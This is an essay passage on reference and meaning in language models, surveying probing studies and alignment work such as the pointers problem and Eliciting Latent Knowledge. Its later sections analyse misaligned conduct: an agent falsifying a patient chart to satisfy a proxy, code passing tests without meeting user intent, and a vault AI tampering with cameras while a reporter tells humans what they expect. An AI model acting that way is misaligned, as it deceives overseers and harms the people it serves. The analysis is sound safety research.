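They think the last option is the most promising for anyone who wants to keep classing models with photocopiers. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should therefore treat the case as some evidence that models have intentions.

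A less dramatic explanation is that the surrounding words identify Robespierre. "The Committee of Public Safety" has a history of use, and Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. But it is unclear what makes the text an act of naming if nobody means it as one. The question is easier for the names that coding agents regularly invent for files and variables. Once an agent has saved a file as "backup_v2", the file system links the name to the file, regardless of what anyone intends.

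### The argument that the words mean nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses an example to support the claim that meaning requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and will take her to be talking about that, but most people would judge that what she said is false. The meaning of "bat" must therefore have depended on Sita's intention and not on how others would understand her.

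Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require a speaker's intentions to be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to say "bat". They argue that a model has nothing comparable because it encodes "bat" as the same vector for both the animal and the equipment.

This is true only of the vector that enters the network. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the language model BERT in which a word's vectors, after the network processes its context, form separate clusters for the word's different senses. If one such vector leads a model to write "bat" about animals and another leads it to write "bat" about cricket, the model has something rather like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that these vectors are not *about* animals or cricket, because they only encode relations among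 tokens. But whether training on text can make a vector be about something is the question at issue, so the argument from intentions cannot settle it independently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from it and give the same outputs. They take this to show that models do not respond to whether text is intelligible. However, English* is intelligible to its speakers, so the example changes only what the text means. An externalist would also expect identical systems to refer to different things if their words have different histories, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

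In their view, a model's output has what they call ersatz meaning because people treat it as if a competent speaker had produced it. They accept that readers can gain knowledge this way. Someone who asks which mammals can fly and reads "bat" in the answer has good reason to take the word to mean the animal. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't make the output less useful.

### Grounding on loan

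Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways a person can get an answer, which are to read and interpret what others have written, or to prompt a model trained on that writing and interpret its output. People also have direct experience of the world, and the model has no equivalent.

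Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. Let H(h) be the set of claims that an ideally careful person in that situation could draw from reliable sources, and A(h) the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound when

A(h) ⊆ H(h)

which means that it adds nothing the sources do not support. On this definition, a hallucination is an unsupported claim, which is different from a false one. If the sources are wrong, an answer can be sound and false.

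The same prompt can come from people in different situations. To be sound whoever sent it, the model's answer to a prompt c must stay within

⋂ H(h), taken over every situation h that leads to the prompt c

Suppose administrators at two companies each ask a model, "Which file is the old backup?" According to the first company's records, it is "march.bak"; according to the second's, it is "june.bak". If the prompt contains only the question, the model can't tell which company is asking. Only a general answer, such as that the old backup is a copy of earlier data, fits both companies' records. Any answer that names a file conflicts with at least one company's records, however well the model's words refer.

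Floridi and colleagues disagree with the externalists less than they seem to, since both accept that any connection a model's words have to the world comes through people. Luke also borrows the name "Peano" from other people, and few would say that he has merely got around the problem of referring to Peano. A text-only learner differs from Luke in borrowing all of its words rather than some. Externalists have not shown that a speaker could not borrow every word, and they offer Izzy as a reason to think one could.

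Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but objects that a word's historical chain of use does not explain how the inherited reference guides a model's behaviour. For example, a model has to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and it does so through its internal states. Explaining those states requires considering how training shaped them.

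### Grounding by selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is about a model's internal states and the outputs that those states help to cause. As Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise it, a state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because its carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

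Information alone would not be enough for reference, because it sets no standard for what counts as a mistake. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. Selection provides that standard. If an animal's alarm call evolved because it carried information about hawks, then a call set off by a pigeon is a false alarm, even if false alarms are common.

Text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. A sentence about uranium carries information about uranium partly because someone measured uranium. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through such indirect chains. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only learner depends on these chains completely, and they consider this a substantial difference from animals.

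For the second condition, they rely mainly on posttraining. Suppose developers train a model to answer medical questions and reward it when its answers agree with laboratory results. One internal state becomes active when a description suggests a bacterial infection. If answers that use this state tend to be right, training strengthens its influence. The laboratory result depends on whether the patient has an infection, so training strengthens the state because it carries information about infections. The state then has the function of indicating infection, and it misrepresents the patient if it becomes active for someone who has only an allergy.

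Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe posttraining as more token prediction on specialised data. That description fits training on example answers, but not training with a reward that depends on a laboratory result or on whether a program runs. Such a reward can favour an answer that no document contains.

Lederman and Mahowald raise the separate problem that, if reference depends on posttraining, the words of a model that has only been pretrained do not refer, even though its text can seem just as meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière now argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference, especially in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next move. Ordinary prose is a harder case because it is often easier to predict what people will write about a patient than to determine what is wrong with the patient,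 and the two can differ.

In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as thermostats, until they work, and he asks what makes a language model different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a tuned controller has a state that represents temperature, because they do not claim that representing something requires a mind. This makes their conclusion more plausible but also more modest, since a model's state can represent infection in this sense without the model understanding what an infection is.

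### When training rewards approval

The argument from posttraining is strongest when the reward depends on the facts, but in the most common method it depends on what people think of the answer. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers to factual questions and are right about 950 of them. A model whose answers follow the facts would get approval 950 times, while one whose answers follow the raters' beliefs would get it all 1,000 times. In the 50 cases where the raters are wrong, training favours internal states that carry information about their beliefs.

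If the raters never made a mistake, both models would score 1,000, and we could not tell from the rewards which kind of state training had selected. As in the problem of water and oxygen, two things that always occur together have the same history. A defender of the selection theory might reply that the facts explain the approval, since raters approve of an answer because they have checked it. That works for raters who check, but a rater who goes by a confident tone or a familiar conclusion rewards the model for producing those instead.

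The second model, which stands in for the raters, adds a further gap because it may give high scores to features that merely accompanied good answers, such as length. Even a checking program creates a gap, because it rewards any code that passes its tests, including code that doesn't do what the user wanted.

Approval-trained models may still represent more than approval, since people often approve of answers because they are true, and most training combines several kinds of reward. But knowing that a model was "trained to be accurate" is not enough to establish what its states represent. We also need to know what the reward depended on, including in cases where it did not match accuracy.

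### Why a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If the theory is right, a system can meet both conditions without sensing the world directly. Text can supply the information, and a reward for accurate answers can provide the selection.

A camera is not sufficient either. A network that learns only to predict pixels might develop states selected to track only patterns in pixels, just as a text-only learner's states might track only patterns in words. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same argument about bodies. If engineers attach a language model to a robot so that it translates spoken commands into instructions for a separate controller, the robot's movement does not give the model new referents, because the model's own states and the reasons they exist have not changed.

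Perception and action still matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn jointly from images, language, readings of the robot's own posture and records of its movements. Training preserves some of such a system's internal states because they help it choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. A state that helps a robot grasp a cup has to carry information about where the cup is. If that information is wrong, the robot will fail to grasp the cup, even if a rater liked its plan.

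Another question is which part of an agent has the representations. An agent may combine a language model with stored memory, a search tool and a program that runs code, and each part has its own history. Developers may have trained the model to give accurate answers long before anyone connected it to a particular company's servers. The model's states could then represent backups in general, even if no part of the agent has a state selected for tracking that company's backups.

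### Contents that do not match human concepts

Selection is also why Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's contents might be alien. The model's training history, the pressures that shaped its states and the conditions under which it succeeds are all unlike a person's. It learns from human words, but training preserves whatever distinctions earn a reward or improve a prediction.

Suppose a model learns to assess patients from hospital notes and is rewarded when a doctor agrees. A useful internal state might track a combination of stable readings, a short stay and no recorded complaints. No English word stands for that combination. It fits most patients who are well, but not some who are well and complain a lot, and it also fits some who are too ill to complain. The state could still represent the combination reliably, and the model might use it whenever it writes "well".

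Here the two theories seem to give different answers. The inheritance theory implies that "well" in the model's output refers to what English speakers mean by it, while the selection theory implies that the state that produced the word represents the mixture. These answers conflict only if a public word has to refer to what the state behind it represents, and the case of elms and beeches suggests that it does not. A person who cannot tell the trees apart has no internal state that tracks elms in particular, but their word "elm" still refers to elms.

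When someone gives an agent instructions, the agent's words can therefore refer to the right thing while its behaviour tracks something else. A gardener who cannot tell elms from beeches might promise to cut down the elm, mean by "elm" what the homeowner means, and cut down the beech. An agent told to keep a patient well could likewise report that the patient is well, using the word in its ordinary sense, while it maintains the mixture of readings and quiet notes. Its report would be false, and could remain so until somebody compared the notes with the patient.

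The shared referent still matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. The gardener's word "elm" referred to elms, so he cut down the wrong tree, and he could have avoided the mistake by asking a botanist which tree was the elm. Luke could look up who proved the theorem. People who defer to others about what a word applies to can also consult them before acting, and this habit, more than the causal chain itself, makes borrowed words safe to act on. Inheriting referents from human usage does not give an agent this habit. Training would have to reward the agent for checking with the people, records or things that could correct it, even when a confident guess would have earned the same approval.

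## Whether language models contain models of the world

An agent's words may not reveal what its internal states track, so researchers have begun to look inside networks. They want to know whether a network trained to predict text stores only which words tend to follow which, or also tracks the situation the words describe.

### What has to be shown

A definition that experimenters can test comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera, and a network turns each image into commands for the motors. Let w be the actual state of the living room, α(w) the image, and f₁ the first part of the network's computation, which ends in some pattern of internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

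g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified state of the room, for instance the robot's position on a floor plan. In practice researchers find g by training a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples to read a stated property off the network's activity. The probe has to be simple, typically a weighted sum, because an elaborate one could work out the position by itself from activity that merely stored the image.

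A successful probe is only initial evidence that a network contains a model of the world. The raw image might show the position so plainly that a probe would work without the network, and a network trained to output its position will encode it. Even when neither explanation applies, the network may not use the representation. Researchers therefore change the internal activity so that the probe detects a different state, and check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

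Under this definition, good performance alone isn't evidence of a world model, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without any model of the game. The definition also doesn't cover whether the network can apply its representation to tasks and situations outside its training, which also matters to anyone who gives an agent instructions.

### Othello-GPT

In the founding experiment, reported in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a string of tokens, with each token standing for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network learned to predict the next token with no description of the board, the two colours or the flipping of discs.

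On new games, the trained network's first choice was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To see whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy on data that excluded every game beginning with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares at best, compared with roughly 26 per cent when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained network, whose activity still carries some trace of the moves it has received. A probe that computed only a weighted sum of the trained network's activity had an error rate above 20 per cent in every layer.

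To test whether the network used this board, they flipped a single disc in its internal activity. If x is the activity and L measures how far the probe's report is from the board they wanted, they repeatedly applied

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α is now the size of the step. They did this in one layer after another, since a later layer could otherwise restore the old board from information elsewhere in the network. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal one it included. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The impossible boards are the more convincing case, because the network cannot have memorised what follows them.

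Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the weighted sum had failed because the probe classified discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc that stays on c3 for ten moves is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so the activity that marks it changes with every move, and no fixed weighted sum can identify the disc as black. When the probe used "mine" and "yours" instead, a weighted sum got 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Editing also became easier, since adding one vector to the activity was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position against 2.72 without the edit.

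The code makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. But the first team had looked for colours, the obvious choice, and had concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. This is a mild example of the alien contents that Coelho Mollo and Millière warned about. Researchers could find it because Othello has few candidate properties to test and a program can compute the true board. A network that processes hospital notes could group patients in far more ways.

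The board representation also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about halfway through the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. By then most of the board is full and a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that doesn't require the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both a shortcut and a board calculation in parallel.

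### Changing the rules and the vocabulary

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reproduced the result with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, a player may place a disc beside any disc of the same colour, and trapped discs disappear. The networks mostly built one internal board for both games, not a separate one for each. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game.

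In the first mixture, many opening sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. On these openings, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. A small group of components in the middle layers determines which rules the network applies. By pushing the activity of these components one way or the other, Chawla and colleagues could raise ordinary Othello's share to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent.

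The result was different for the second mixture, where a long sequence that is legal in both games almost always comes from ordinary Othello, because the variant allows so many other moves. On these sequences, the probe for ordinary Othello read about 99 per cent of squares correctly in one middle layer, and the probe for the variant about 67 per cent. In effect, the network represented the board of the likelier game accurately, while its representation of the other board deteriorated.

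Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that each stood for a different square than in the ordinary game. The directions in the network's activity that marked the squares looked unrelated in the two vocabularies, with a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. A single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, whereas the best-fitting rotation of shuffled directions gives only 0.68. The network had learned the same structure under both vocabularies, which is good evidence that the structure is more than a record of tokens. It also means that the structure looks the same from inside the network whichever vocabulary is used, much as Putnam's sentences stay true when their words change referents.

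### Maps and bridges in ordinary language models

Ordinary prose has no fixed rules and no program that computes the true state of the world, so the evidence is less complete. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models, which were trained on text, tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, people and works. They trained probes to predict a location or date from a weighted sum of the model's activity at the last token of each input. The scores below are for the largest model on inputs not used to train the probes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

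| What the probe predicted | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | Caspian Sea | 0.911 |
| Position of places in the United States | Fenway Park | 0.864 |
| Position of places in New York City | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | Cleopatra | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | A headline about the Hajj | 0.746 |

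*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a probe that allows for curved representations on two of these collections, and again recovered release dates and American locations from the smallest Llama-2 model.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the probe could do well even if the model had no map and represented only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples, then place every French town in the middle of France. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. That share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out, where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but at the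 wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark cautiously interpret this as a sign that the model has its own spatial layout, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a different doubt. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, so the model may have inherited its layout without learning much. This doesn't undermine the claim that a text-only learner gets enough from its data, since the counts come from text, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the network has built a model that it reasons with. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track latitude or date, but they only conjecture that the map belongs to a fuller model used for inference.

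Editing internal activity has a clear effect on the output of at least one large commercial model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that reaches its highest levels only when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. When they raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, because the pattern responds to many descriptions of it and affects the model's output. But the pattern also responds to photographs, and a model trained on photographs cannot show what a model can learn from text alone. Representing one topic is also much less than modelling a situation, such as which of two files is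 older.

### Programs and the Java test

Programs are a better test than prose because every instruction has an exact effect. Bender and Koller imagined a model that trains on Java code without seeing any of it run and must then execute a program. The closest experiment, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), used Karel, a small teaching language for moving a robot around a grid.

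Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five pairs of grids, before and after, followed by a program of six to ten robot instructions that turns each first grid into the second. The texts never showed the grids in between, and the network was trained only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids. As it wrote, a probe could extract from the network's internal states where the robot would be after each instruction, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would block it. The best probe's accuracy averaged about 82 per cent. In the second half of training, the probe's accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

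Jin and Rinard tested whether the network stored only the instructions, leaving the probe to learn what they do. They left the network unchanged, reran the same programs with the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" exchanged, and trained a new probe to read the new positions from the original activity. If the network had stored only the instructions, the new probe should have done as well as the first, because the activity would favour neither set of meanings. With a medium-sized probe, accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.7 per cent after the exchange, and to 66.7 per cent when every instruction changed its meaning.

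The larger drop in the probe's accuracy is the weaker evidence because the second set of meanings gives the probe more changes to decode. All five instructions move or turn the robot, whereas in the original language two of them handle markers and leave the robot where it is. Exchanging left and right is a fairer control. It produces only a small drop, but this is expected because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network represents the robot's state. It doesn't show that the network uses the state to choose its next instruction, because nobody edited the network's activity to test whether the choice would change.

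This only partly answers the Java test. The five pairs of grids are in effect unit tests, and Bender and Koller had allowed that a learner might get meaning from unit tests if its developer equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's network was not equipped in this way, which supports Michael's point that training on prediction alone favors working out what a test means. But the network wrote programs to fit given results, whereas the Java test requires working out the result of a given program. Current assistants can often do this for short programs without running them. However, developers have also rewarded many of these assistants for code that runs correctly, so their success is little evidence of what a learner could get from the text of programs alone.

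### From a described scene to the next word

A network that reads about a situation also has to connect it with what people in the situation say. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this connection using transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what is happening in the room, such as a child asking for a new book. The researchers gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and another for speech, so the token for "book" in a note had no more in common with the token for a spoken "book" than with the one for a spoken "horse".

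After training, they gave the network a scene and the beginning of a remark, such as "I love this", and measured how much the right object in the scene helped. For the word "book" the measure is the average of

log P(book | scene with a book) − log P(book | scene with another object)

over ten scenes and 99 other objects. If the probability of "book" were 0.2 with a book in the scene and 0.02 with a toy, for example, the difference would be log 10, or about 2.3. The right object consistently made the spoken word easier to predict, by more than simple counts of words that occur together could explain. In the middle layers, Wu and colleagues found attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens, which carried the object in the scene forward to the point where the network chose the word. LSTMs, an older design that squeezes everything it has read into a running summary,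 did not learn the connection.

Wu and colleagues call this symbol grounding, but in the first experiment the "environment" consists of words that a transcriber typed. Connecting symbols to other symbols is neither what Harnad meant by the term nor referential grounding. They found similar results when they replaced the transcriber's notes with photographs, using an image network that had learned from pictures alone. That version no longer concerns text-only learners, but it is more relevant to instructions because it shows a mechanism by which what is in front of an agent could affect which word it uses.

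### Good directions from an incoherent map

Evidence against the view that language models contain models of the world comes mainly from testing networks on situations unlike those in their training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The networks gave good directions between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. But when the team drew the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist.

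Two different series of turns can bring a taxi to the same crossing, and the possible continuations from there are the same however the taxi arrived. The test for a coherent map checks whether a network allows the same continuations after both series. One network, trained on random routes, passed every time when the test looked a single turn ahead, but half the time when it looked at longer continuations. Language models are usually judged one step ahead, which would have missed this fault.

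They applied similar tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on 20 million random games passed, producing nearly perfect games even after the team replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had also trained a version on about 112,000 games between strong players. It failed as soon as a replacement took it off course, although a probe could read about 90 per cent of the squares from its activity. So even when a probe can read most of the board from a network's activity, the network may be unable to handle an unusual but legal position. The training data probably explains the difference between the versions. The second had far fewer games to learn from, and strong players never make most of the moves that the rules allow.

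An agent pursuing a goal will normally encounter situations that depart from the routine. A coding agent that has read thousands of accounts of routine clean-ups may appear to understand backups until it works for a company that keeps its backups on the same volume as the live data.

### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 the same line of work turned from states to laws. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then used a small amount of further data to teach it a new task, which was to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, the force between bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

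F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. A network that already contained this law should need only a few examples to extend it correctly. Instead, when the team searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions, they got one that made no physical sense.

Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, a network that has learned the shapes of orbits can predict where a planet will be next without representing forces. The result therefore rules out only one particular model of the solar system and leaves open what the network has instead. It still matters for anyone who wants to give such a system instructions, because an instruction about force would have no obvious internal quantity to refer to, even though the network predicts the force's effects.

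In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that each work locally and whose variables do not match the natural ones. The proposal is about neural networks in general, and Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment. But the description fits the taxi and orbit results well, and also the shortcut Othello-GPT takes late in the game.

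### Representations that go unused

An agent usually learns about a particular company or ward from its prompt, after training has ended, so it has to build a representation of the place from that text and then act on it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often build the representation but fail to use it.

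In one kind of task, each cell of a hidden grid has the name of a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits in the order that a random walk passes them, so neighbours in the list are neighbours on the grid. It then gives a few pairs of fruits that illustrate a move of two steps to the right, and the model must make the same move from another fruit. The models' internal activity encoded the grid, but open models still struggled to answer, and the strongest commercial reasoning models were not reliable either.

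The grid, like the Othello board, has symmetries, so the words "to the right" would not have specified a direction. The experimenters therefore had to show the move by example.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples before the question, and accuracy improved in all nine models they tested. Each example had its own walk and placement of the fruits, so the model could not copy an answer. A probe could read the grid about equally well with and without the examples, so the models had not built a better grid, but its encoding had moved to a different part of the activity. Compared with removing an equal amount of unrelated activity, removing the grid information also did more harm when the examples were present.

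This suggests that the models in the earlier study had the information but did not use it, so a successful probe is weak evidence that an agent will act on the information the probe detects. Matsutani and colleagues report that examples from other worlds also helped with tasks for web agents. Someone who wants an agent to act on a list of a company's servers might therefore include solved cases from other companies along with the list.

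### What the structure is attached to

A world model changes the problem of reference because it lets words connect to something other than words. In a network like Othello-GPT, the token for a square is tied to an internal state that changes during the game and affects what the network does next. If a model of ordinary text has a similar state for whether a file has a newer copy, its use of "old backup" can depend on that state as well as on the phrases that usually surround the term.

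None of these experiments shows that the structure refers to the world, because the experimenters supplied that link themselves. The Othello probe has a separate readout for each square, and the team trained it on boards whose squares already had names. If the team had shuffled the names beforehand, each readout would have scored just as well under its new name, and the edits would still have worked if the moves had been renamed to match. Similarly, the probe for Llama-2's map could roughly place a country left out of its training in relation to the others, but it needed examples from people to learn where on Earth the map belongs.

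Externalists can reply that a probe is the wrong way to find out what a model's internal states refer to. On their view, "Paris" in the training text already refers to Paris, and if training selected an internal state because it tracks Paris, then that state is about the city whatever names an experimenter gives it. That may be right, but then the history of the words and the training, rather than the world model itself, connects the model to the world. Freeborn's account also separates the model from its connection to the world. It requires an internal model that follows real regularities, along with stable "bridge principles" that couple the model to its target.

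Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner loses its coupling to the room it is in because someone feeds it recorded images from the flat next door. A probe would still read a position on a floor plan, and editing that position would still turn the wheels. But the robot would drive into the sofa, because its excellent model would be of a different room.

Experimenters could check their probes against the true board or the true coordinates. Someone who wants an agent to act on whatever internal state represents a patient's being well has to find that state without known correct answers to compare with, and the agent's categories for patients may not include being well.

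## Pointing at what the speaker cares about inside another agent's model

A doctor reads a patient's temperature, listens to the patient's answers and infers a condition that would explain both, because nobody observes directly that a patient is well. A quantity that a model infers but never observes is called a latent variable. Most of what people want, such as a friend's happiness or a backup that would restore the data, depends on latent variables. So a person who tells an agent to keep the patient well relies on a match between a latent variable in their own model and something in the agent's model, even if the agent has a good model of the ward and uses "well" with its ordinary referent.

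The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, a name he took from posts by Abram Demski, another researcher in the field. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what that correspondence consists in. To make the question precise, he treats the person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action a that maximises

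E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for all the variables in the person's model, u(X) for how much the person values each way they could turn out, and do(a) for taking the action. E marks an expected value, so the person only ever has an estimate of u. But the person wants u itself to be high. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, even if they will never find out.

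In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what someone values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. Some pictures from other worlds show mass graves, probably in news reports, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers mass killings to stay out of the news, even though the person answered every question honestly.

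Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would help only if the person could foresee what each action would lead to. Watching how people behave isn't enough either, because their choices can't show whether they care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect.

### A hundred cases that agree

A small invented case shows how the wrong variable can survive training. An agent learns to judge whether patients are well from 100 labelled cases. In 80 of them the patient is well and the chart says so, and in the other 20 the patient is ill and the chart says that. Let W be the hypothesis that the labels follow the patient's condition, and C the hypothesis that they follow the chart. Both predict all 100 labels perfectly, so by Bayes' rule

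P(C | labels) / P(W | labels) = P(C) / P(W)

and the training leaves the odds between the two hypotheses exactly where they started. In case 101, a nurse has copied yesterday's readings into the chart of a patient who now has a fever. An agent that learned W judges the patient ill, and one that learned C judges the patient well.

The 100 cases do say something about how often this will happen. If the chart is wrong in a share r of cases, the chance of seeing no error in 100 is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That is 37 per cent when r is 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent when r is 3 per cent. So the chart is probably wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, provided the ward carries on as before. But an agent that acts on the ward can change how often the chart is wrong. Suppose it has two plans:

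| Plan | Chance that the chart says "well" | Chance that the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Re-enter yesterday's readings | 1.00 | 0.60 |

An agent that pursues W treats the patient, while one that pursues C re-enters the readings. The chart was reliable during training partly because nobody was trying to make it show "well". Agents trained in simulated environments have made similar mistakes.

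Adding one training case where the chart is wrong and the label comes from a doctor who has examined the patient would rule out C, but not the hypothesis that the labels match what the doctor would conclude. That hypothesis agrees with W unless the doctor is mistaken.

### Translating what a model knows, or predicting what people would say

An agent whose model represents the patient's real condition might still not report it honestly when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether training can produce honest answers to such questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage looks good to them. Such a plan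 might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

To predict the footage from a camera it has tampered with, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The proposal is therefore to train a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those situations.

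At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answer on every case that people judge correctly, and any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, just as raters' mistakes favour a model that tracks their beliefs. When a plan hides the theft too well for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

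Christiano and colleagues go through several ways to favour the translator and construct a counterexample to each:

- **Better labels.** A person could operate the vault, devise tampering that would fool other people, and label the results. But the simulator could learn to check for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss tricks that no person would.
- **A penalty for complexity.** Simulating a person requires a whole model of what people believe, so translation might be simpler. But a person's model stays the same size while the predictor's can grow, and translating from a huge model could become the more complicated job.
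- **A penalty for waiting.** The predictor may work out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so a translator could answer earlier. But suppose the thief begins by rigging the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft. The predictor can then infer what people will believe before it has worked out whether the thief takes anything.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, adds a counterexample to the strategy of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage.

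These counterexamples show only that each method could fail, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately abandon a method as soon as they can describe a consistent scenario in which it fails. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would most naturally answer by translating. But they don't think it is obvious which reporter training would find, and an agent's good record on cases that people can check does not settle that question.

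### When the agent's model has no such variable

Translation also requires the agent's model to contain something to translate. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt whichever model predicts the footage best, but note that this model might contain nothing like "diamond" or "robber". They doubt that an AI will think purely in terms of some deeper physics, and worry more about messy internal structures that people would not recognise as concepts.

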